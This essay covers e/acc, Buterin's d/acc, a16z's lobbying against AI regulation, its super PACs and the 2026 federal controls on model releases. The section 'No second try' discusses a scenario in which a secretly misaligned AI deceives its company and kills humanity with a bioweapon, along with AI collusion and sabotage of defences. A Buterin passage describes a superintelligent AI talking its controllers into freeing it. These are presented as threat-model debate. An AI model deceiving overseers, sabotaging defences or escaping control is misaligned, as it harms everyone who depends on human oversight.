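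Verdon and bayeslord based the movement on thermodynamics. The physicist Jeremy England hypothesised that, under some conditions, matter with a steady supply of energy tends to settle into arrangements that absorb and dissipate more of it, which might help explain how life began. Verdon and bayeslord extend this to intelligence and markets, which find new sources of energy and use them to grow. On this view, a civilisation that uses more and more energy is continuing a tendency of the universe, and people should speed it up.

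The last step doesn't follow. Physics might favour systems that dissipate more energy, but a forest fire dissipates a lot of energy and nobody has a duty to spread it. The principle would also favour machines over people if machines turned out to be better at capturing energy. The founders accepted this, and wrote in 2022 that e/acc has no particular loyalty to biological life.

Andreessen says the techno-capital machine may be "the most pro-human thing there is" and that all the machines work for us. Land, the source of the term, expected capital and machine intelligence to escape human control. Andreessen adopts Land's concept but assumes that people will stay in control. The only reason he gives is that people have always been the masters of technology.

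Even so, Andreessen and the movement helped each other. He added "e/acc" to his Twitter profile and named its founders as saints. This gave a half-joking online group the backing of a famous investor, and its members spread his arguments. By November 2023, Unchained, a cryptocurrency publication, counted him as a member. In 2025 Andreessen and Ellis were still discussing e/acc's thermodynamic roots.

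### Buterin's alternative

Buterin created Ethereum, the second most valuable blockchain, as a teenager. On 27 November 2023 he published a 10,000-word reply to the manifesto, by Fortune's (2023) count. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, noted that both Andreessen and people worried about AI had shared the reply.

*My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023) agrees with Andreessen on more points than most critics do. Buterin points to the rise in life expectancy over the last century, which far exceeds the effect of both world wars, and says that delaying technology by even a decade does enormous harm. He thinks American drug regulators are far too cautious, and notes that fears about limits to growth helped inspire forced sterilisation in India.

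Buterin disagrees with Andreessen about how problems get solved. He credits deliberate effort, not an "inexorable 'techno-capital machine'". In his view, one version of a civilisation's technology often causes a problem and the next version fixes it, but only because people decide to fix it. The ozone layer is recovering because governments signed the Montreal Protocol. Solar panels became cheap after decades in which worry about the climate attracted engineers and public money.

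Buterin argues that AI is a new kind of mind that may overtake ours, so he compares it to humans overtaking apes rather than to the telephone or the printing press. There are very few cases of one kind of mind overtaking another to learn from. A hostile superintelligence might leave no survivors, unlike climate change or nuclear war. He also worries about futures in which everyone survives. He asks readers to imagine being the legal slave of an eight-year-old. Most adults could talk the child into signing a paper that freed them, and a superintelligent AI under human orders would be in the adult's position. Dictators would also gain, because they have always needed soldiers and officials who might refuse an order, and robots would not refuse.

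His proposal is d/acc. The "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential, the last meaning that society should speed up some technologies relative to others. He takes that idea from effective altruists, who call it differential technology development. He adds a political argument. Switzerland could afford weak central government partly because mountains make it hard to invade, and he wants technology to do for everyone what the mountains did for the Swiss. He divides it into four areas:

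- Large-scale physical defence, above all infrastructure that keeps working when supply chains fail.
- Biological defence, such as air filtering, early detection of epidemics and vaccines that any country can make.
- Cyber defence, for cases where everyone can agree who the attacker is, as when somebody breaks into a digital wallet.
- Information defence, for cases where people disagree about that. His example is Community Notes, which shows corrections on Twitter only when users from across the political spectrum rate them as helpful.

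Buterin also doubts some accelerationists' hope that many companies with many AIs will keep AI safe by holding one another in check. Ethereum has tried to prevent any one program from running most of its network, and the leading program's share fell from over 70% to under 45%, but only through constant deliberate effort. Many ordinary markets drift towards monopoly, although Andreessen's manifesto says that "Markets prevent monopolies and cartels". In AI the drift could be much faster, because the strongest system could improve itself and pull away from the rest.

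Buterin doesn't favour a government-run monopoly either. In nine small online polls, he asked whether people would rather see one body control advanced AI or delay it by ten years for everybody. Delay won every time, though his followers are not a random sample. For the long run, he favours merging with AI, first through tools that keep a person involved at each step, then through brain implants and perhaps eventually by uploading minds to computers. This is the strangest part of the essay, and it assumes that brain technology will arrive before an independent superintelligence does, which Buterin gives little reason to expect.

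### Later revisions

In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Buterin concedes safety researchers' point that if superintelligence is only a few years away, building good things faster is not enough, and somebody has to slow down the dangerous ones. He suggests legal liability first, mainly for the people who use an AI, but also for the owners of any equipment that an AI hacks into and uses to cause a catastrophe. This would give owners a reason to secure their equipment beforehand.

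If that proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless they received three signatures every week from major international bodies. The signatures would work for all chips or none, so no government could quietly exempt its army. He admits this would only give people more time, since a laptop five years from now can probably do what a supercomputer does today.

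This is far from the position of Andreessen, who would measure the year's delay by the deaths it caused. It also conflicts somewhat with Buterin's own distrust of central power, because three international bodies would be able to shut down nearly all advanced AI. All three would have to sign to keep it running, which makes it easier to stop than to continue.

In February 2026 Buterin still rejected "undifferentiated acceleration", HODL FM reported. He then debated Verdon on a16z's cryptocurrency podcast, and the firm reposted the conversation in April as *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026). Buterin and Verdon discussed thermodynamics, open hardware and whether to slow AI down, and much of their dispute was over whether anyone can steer progress. Steering would be close to futile if e/acc's physics were right, but the ozone layer is a good counterexample. In *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency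 in the AI Era*, Buterin, Dew and Pande (2026) later discussed "sanctuary technology", systems that protect people without taking away their freedom to act.

### No second try

The main objection to d/acc is that if the first misaligned superintelligence can kill everyone, there will be no chance to correct the mistake. Smog, acid rain and the hole in the ozone layer, by contrast, had all existed for years before anybody fixed them. The objection applies with more force to Andreessen, who says that technology can solve any problem technology creates.

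Buterin's answer is to build the defences first. He developed this idea in *My response to AI 2027* (2025), which discusses a scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and others. In the scenario's darker ending, a company trusts an AI that is secretly misaligned, and the AI wipes out humanity with a biological weapon. Buterin replied that a world with that much technology would also have far better protection. He argued that if the strongest AI can cover the countryside in factories by 2030, the second strongest can install air filters and sensors in buildings.

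Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, accepted that a rival AI on humanity's side could block any particular attack, but worried that there might not be one. The leading companies might merge, or the rival might be six months behind, which he thought would be too late. The alignment researcher Abram Demski added that the defences would themselves come from AI, so misaligned systems working together could build bad defences. Yudkowsky asked why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis, if defence naturally keeps pace with attack.

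Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI might advance, was more hopeful. He suggested that a company could ask its AI and, separately, human experts for the 50 best defensive projects. If the AI missed an obviously good project, that would be evidence of sabotage. Kokotajlo doubted that a gap in a list would persuade enough people to act, and Davidson agreed that a company was unlikely to make the effort. Davidson also thought a six-month lag might not matter if an AI takeover needed years of construction.

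The disagreement therefore depends mainly on whether a trustworthy AI of nearly equal strength exists when it is needed, and less on air filters. Defences built earlier, by people or by weaker AI, would help in either case. Kokotajlo agrees there is more room for them if superintelligence takes longer to arrive.

### Whether defence keeps up

Defence should be able to keep up with attacks more easily in computer security than in most other fields, because a software fix can reach the whole world in days. Andreessen's argument in his June essay also relied on AI for defence.

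In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin takes his evidence from cryptocurrency. Anyone who could break into users' wallets could have stolen hundreds of billions of dollars anonymously, yet most of the money was still there after more than a decade. He also mentions security chips in phones, and browsers that stop an online program from reading other files on the computer. The wallets were a serious test of security, but only against people using the software of 2023 at best, so they show little about an attacker that is better at hacking than any person.

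Defence can also undermine decentralisation, although d/acc is supposed to promote both. Buterin admits that the fight against spam has concentrated email among a few large providers and made it very hard to start a new one. The internet could become safer in this way but more centralised than he wants.

People also may not install a defence once it has been invented, which weakens Andreessen's claim that there is "no question" AI will make the world safer. In the same discussion as Kokotajlo, Yudkowsky pointed out that even after Covid, governments did not shut down gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, let alone invest heavily in defences before the next disaster. This is a reason to favour Buterin's plan to make the owners of insecure equipment liable.

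Buterin would rather protect potential victims than hunt down attackers, because a powerful AI could take over a central surveillance system and use it to attack. Kokotajlo also prefers protection where it works, but he notes that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, since nobody can make everyone invulnerable. Buterin himself wrote in 2023 that he did not want a world in which everyone has to wear body armour. For superintelligence, Kokotajlo thinks the best strategy is to make sure that the most powerful AIs are aligned at every stage, in which case weaker misaligned ones might be tolerable.

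## Andreessen Horowitz's lobbying and Andreessen's turn to Trump

Andreessen's manifesto called techno-optimism a material philosophy, not a political one. Less than nine months later, he and Horowitz announced that a16z would support politicians who helped technology startups and oppose those who hindered them, regardless of the politicians' party or positions on other issues.

### The Little Tech Agenda

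Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) published *The Little Tech Agenda* on 5 July 2024, four months before the presidential election. They call startups "Little Tech" and say bad government policy has become the greatest threat to them. Big companies, they write, start small, grow powerful and then get the government to pass rules that no newcomer can meet. They blame this regulatory capture for cartels and for stagnation in the wider economy, where productivity grows more slowly than it did before the 1970s despite fifty years of computers.

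The argument is strongest on the cost of compliance. Suppose a rule costs every AI developer $2 million a year in lawyers and audits. A company with $10 billion in revenue could easily afford it, but a startup with $3 million in the bank would run out of money within two years.

a16z's answer is to regulate how people use AI and leave companies free to develop models. If somebody used a chatbot to cheat pensioners, fraud law would punish the swindler, and the model's developer would have no special duties. That works well for ordinary crimes. It works badly for something like an engineered epidemic, because no court could make the culprit pay for the damage and punishment would come too late. Lawmakers can also protect startups more directly, by exempting small developers from the rules.

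### Biden's order and open-weight models

a16z's campaign had begun the previous autumn. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI. Developers had to tell the government about their safety tests if they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold above the models then on the market. Biden also asked the Commerce Department to study open-weight models. The worry was that users can strip out such a model's safeguards and that its developer can't recall it.

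A few days later a16z sent Biden a letter, which Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, also signed. The signatories argued that the order defined risky models too broadly and could burden small companies, and that open models make AI safer because more people can inspect them. In July 2024 the Commerce Department concluded in its study that there was not enough evidence to justify restricting open weights, and recommended monitoring them instead. The Biden administration thus gave a16z what it wanted on open weights in the same month that the firm's founders announced their support for Trump.

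### The endorsement of Trump

Andreessen and Horowitz announced their support on their own podcast in mid-July 2024. They gave three main policy reasons:

- **AI.** They read out the Republican platform's promise to repeal Biden's order, and Andreessen said they had "confirmed all this" with Trump over a three-hour dinner.
- **Cryptocurrency.** Horowitz called a16z the world's largest blockchain investor and accused Gary Gensler, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, of campaigning against the industry.
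- **Tax.** Biden had proposed a minimum tax of 25% on households worth more than $100 million, counting gains on assets they had not sold. Andreessen said this would make startups unworkable, since a founder can be rich on paper and have little cash.

The tax objection is weaker than it sounds, because Biden's proposal would have let people whose assets were mostly unsellable defer much of the tax in exchange for a charge. Crypto and tax policy also directly affected the two men's own fortunes, though that doesn't make their reasons insincere.

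They also complained about access. According to extracts in Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, Horowitz said they had met Biden's chief of staff, his national security adviser and his commerce secretary, but had failed to see Biden himself. Gensler had turned down at least half a dozen requests. Horowitz's own support for Trump did not last through the campaign. In October he told a16z's staff that he would give money to Kamala Harris, whom he knew personally.

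### What officials said in May 2024

After the election, Andreessen gave a more dramatic reason. On Joe Rogan's podcast in November 2024, and on Bari Weiss's in December, he described meetings in Washington that spring as alarming. He said officials had told him not to fund AI startups, because the government intended to allow only two or three large AI companies and to control them closely. He said he objected that the mathematics of AI was already public, and they replied that the government had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War and could do the same again. He told Weiss that he and Horowitz left those meetings having decided to endorse Trump.

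Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, responded on Ezra Klein's podcast in March 2025. He remembered meeting Andreessen once, though he was not sure it was the same meeting, and said they had discussed startups and competition. He did not confirm the threat. He pointed to the administration's record, including the 2023 order's section on promoting competition, and added that the cost of training the largest models was pushing the industry towards big companies.

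Both sides agree that the meetings happened. Andreessen and his partner, Horowitz, are the only sources for the alleged plan, and no recording or official document has come out to support their account. Horowitz's remarks on the July podcast are the best evidence of what they heard, because he made them only two months after the meetings. He complained that people in the White House "know that startups aren't going to be important" and that only a few companies would be able to build big models.

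That is a forecast, but by December Andreessen was describing a policy. A startup investor could easily have taken an official's prediction that only three companies would be able to afford the largest models as a statement of intent. Someone in the room may actually have made the threat, but the Commerce Department's decision on open weights that July is hard to reconcile with a settled plan to exclude every other company.

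### California's SB 1047

The fight over liability took place in California, where State Senator Scott Wiener had introduced SB 1047. The bill would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, and take reasonable care to prevent disasters, such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage. The state's attorney general could have sued developers who didn't comply.

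Martin Casado, the a16z partner who led much of the firm's opposition, compared this liability to policing software developers. At an event that Fortune (2024) reported on, he called the liability a break with 30 to 40 years of policy and said SB 1047 was the worst of the AI bills then before American lawmakers. Another speaker said there were about 600 state AI bills.

The $100 million threshold spared nearly every startup, which weakens the Little Tech argument against the bill. The bill's effect on open-weight models was a better reason to object. A company that released one could have faced a lawsuit over what someone else did with an altered copy, unless that person had spent at least $10 million on the alterations. Startups that build on Meta's free models therefore had reason to fear that Meta would stop releasing them.

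The legislature passed the bill in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered expensive models regardless of whether anyone used them for something risky, which is close to a16z's view. But he also wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, which is an argument for regulating more developers, including startups.

### Overriding the states

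Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, and a16z turned to preemption, a federal rule that overrides state laws on the same subject. The firm again argues from fixed costs, since a startup that sells online would have to follow fifty sets of rules. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed that provision by 99 votes to 1.

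In December 2025 Trump tried to do some of this himself, signing an order in which he threatened to withhold federal money from states that regulate AI and told the attorney general to sue them. The following week a16z offered Congress its own proposals, according to The Daily Upside's *Silicon Valley’s Most Prestigious VC Pitches AI Regulatory Ideas to Congress*. The firm wanted federal law to govern how companies develop models, while states would police harmful uses within their borders. By June 2026, according to the law firm Pillsbury, the Justice Department had joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, and members of both parties had drafted a bill to suspend certain state AI laws temporarily.

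A single national rulebook would help small companies, and it could still be strong. But the 2025 moratorium would have removed state rules without replacing them with federal ones.

### Leading the Future

In August 2025 a16z's founders and others launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Moore (2025), in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook*, reported that the network began with $100 million and aimed to defeat candidates who wanted stricter regulation. One arm spends on Democrats, another on Republicans, and a third joined in October 2026 to support candidates who favour data centres.

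Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in the writer Molly White's database on technology money in politics, lists the donations. Andreessen and Horowitz each gave $12.5 million on 22 August 2025 and again on 11 February 2026, for a combined $50 million. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave $25 million in September 2025. The database lists a total of $80.8 million for the super PACs. The network claimed $125 million for the second half of 2025 alone, but NOTUS (2026) noted that this included nonprofit groups. One of them, Build American AI, does not have to name its donors, so outsiders can't check the difference.

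The network's rival is Public First, which wants stronger safeguards. Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit, on condition that it spend none of the money on elections. By late June, groups that favoured safety rules had outspent their opponents, by nearly $28 million to $22 million, according to Fortune (2026).

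In March, Leading the Future's candidates won all three of the Republican primaries it had entered in Texas and North Carolina, as Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) reported. All three were running in safe Republican seats. The network's main target was Alex Bores, a Democrat in the New York State Assembly who was running for Congress in Manhattan and had co-written the RAISE Act, a state law on the safety of the most advanced models. The network spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to Sataua's *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (2026). Practically all the money the network spent on attacking candidates in 2026 went on Bores. He lost the June primary to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the network made an example of Bores without getting an opponent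 of regulation nominated.

The network was much more cautious in the general election. On 26 October it still had $34 million in the bank, and Sledge calculated that the two rival networks together had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general election races. Its biggest gamble was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by 51.1% to 46.7%. The Republican the network backed in Montana's 1st District also lost, but a Democrat it backed in Florida won.

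Public First called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation, but most of the Republicans it backed in close races also lost. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, adds that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on the same day. Republicans did badly overall that night, so the results can't show how many votes the issue of AI decided.

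A super PAC's overall win rate is a poor guide to what its money achieves. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, showed this with Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that a16z also funds and on which Leading the Future is modelled. Fairshake won all 74 races where its candidate was already the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. It can still buy goodwill by backing candidates who are certain to win. But to frighten legislators, a super PAC needs a record of defeating candidates who might have won, and after November neither Fairshake nor Leading the Future has much of one.

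### Who the bootleggers were

Confino (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the ‘big companies’*, reported that in July 2023 Andreessen was still calling the big AI companies bootleggers who wanted rules to keep out competitors. If he was right, those companies should have supported the bills that followed. Besides SB 1047 and the federal moratorium, the main test of his claim is California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

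| Measure | Supported it | Opposed it or tried to weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | Elon Musk, the owner of xAI; Anthropic, cautiously, once legislators had amended it | OpenAI, Google, Meta, a16z |
| Ten-year ban on state AI laws (2025) | a16z; lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft | Anthropic |
| SB 53 (2025) | Anthropic | a16z; OpenAI, which wanted compliance with federal or European rules to count instead |

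Most of the large companies did the opposite of what Andreessen predicted, and OpenAI is the clearest case. Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in 2023, but fifteen months later his company opposed SB 1047, a much milder state bill. OpenAI's president then paid for a campaign for light federal regulation, so it seems unlikely that the company wanted a federal cartel and opposed SB 1047 only because it came from a state.

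Anthropic fits the charge better, since it is a large company that supports rules and would gain if its rivals had to spend as much on safety as it does. Yet it persuaded legislators to weaken SB 1047 by removing a proposed state agency and most of the provisions for enforcement before harm occurs. A company trying to keep out competitors would have had little reason to ask for these changes, although they also spared Anthropic some trouble.

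a16z's own record fits the theory at least as well, in the version that covers deregulation. The firm owns a stake in OpenAI, Andreessen sits on Meta's board, and in November 2024 he and Horowitz published a joint statement on AI policy with the heads of Microsoft. On all three measures in the table, a16z was on the same side as at least one of the giants that Little Tech is supposed to be fighting. Startups do have interests of their own here, especially in free access to open-weight models. But on liability and state laws, what a16z wanted for small companies was also what most of the biggest ones wanted.

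### Federal control of AI releases in 2026

In spring 2026, Andreessen was telling podcast audiences that Biden's "ruinous" attacks on AI were over and unlikely to return, according to Techdirt's *Trump’s AI Oversight Plan Is Everything VCs Claimed To Hate*. By then, Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model unusually good at hacking, and the White House was reconsidering its policy.

On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order giving federal agencies until 1 August to design a voluntary system under which developers would submit their most advanced models to the government up to 30 days before release (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*). The order explicitly does not create a mandatory licensing requirement.

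Ten days later the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's two best models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after Amazon reported a way around Fable's safeguards. The controls barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those in the United States and those who worked for Anthropic. Mowshowitz explained in *American Government Takes Down Claude* that this meant a complete shutdown because Anthropic could not check its users' citizenship. The company called the response "disproportionate" and warned that the same approach could halt every new release across the industry, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026).

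On 26 June the government let Anthropic share Mythos 5 with more than 100 approved companies, and it lifted the remaining restrictions on 1 July. Meanwhile OpenAI, at the government's request, limited its new GPT-5.6 to about 20 approved partners. It got permission for a general release around 8 July.

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article in the legal publication Lawfare, calls the result a de facto licensing system. Adam Conner works for the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, but an anonymous AI executive quoted in The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026) also described "a de facto European-style licensing regime." Dean Ball, who wrote Trump's original AI plan, thought the government's concerns were entirely legitimate but its reaction was probably excessive.

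The system lacks most of what makes licensing tolerable. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but would not publish it, so nobody outside knows what a model must do to pass. The legal basis is also doubtful. A Biden-era rule would have created an export category for model weights, but Trump's Commerce Department rescinded it in May 2025, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog. In the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner argues that Biden's 2023 order was small by comparison. Under Biden, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to let a government institute test their models, but the institute could not block a release.

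Andreessen had said that Biden's approach would bring "tyranny far beyond anything even imagined" by the last century's communists and fascists. Trump's controls are closer to what Andreessen says he heard in May 2024, because officials now decide when a few large companies may release their best models and to whom. But they don't match his whole account, since nobody has forbidden AI startups or classified any mathematics.

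In late 2025, on a podcast with Horowitz and David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, Andreessen said that AI was proving "hyperdemocratizing", since some 600 million people already used it. Nonzero's *Is Marc Andreessen just flat-out dumb?* objected that the number of users doesn't show who controls the technology. The June shutdown seven months later bears on this dispute, because a single letter from the commerce secretary cut off every customer of two leading models.

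a16z's public response has been slight. Around the time of the export controls, Coinlive reported, Andreessen posted a long satire on X that mocked both sides of the argument over AI regulation and came to no single conclusion. Mike Masnick, the editor of Techdirt, had looked for any sign of regret from Andreessen or Horowitz and found none. Masnick concludes that policy was never the point, and that they backed Trump because he took their calls and Biden did not. He relies heavily on the investor Jason Calacanis, who gave that explanation of Silicon Valley's attitude in an interview. Calacanis doesn't speak for a16z, however, and said he was describing how business people think, not what he believed himself. The complaints about unanswered requests on the 2024 podcast are better evidence that access mattered to the two men, but they spent much of the same episode on policy.

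Horowitz also said on that podcast that when things happen that do need regulation, "then we should regulate them". A model that can break into computer systems arguably needs regulation, so a16z could defend federal action against it without contradicting itself. The firm would find it much harder to defend secret standards and government lists of approved customers.
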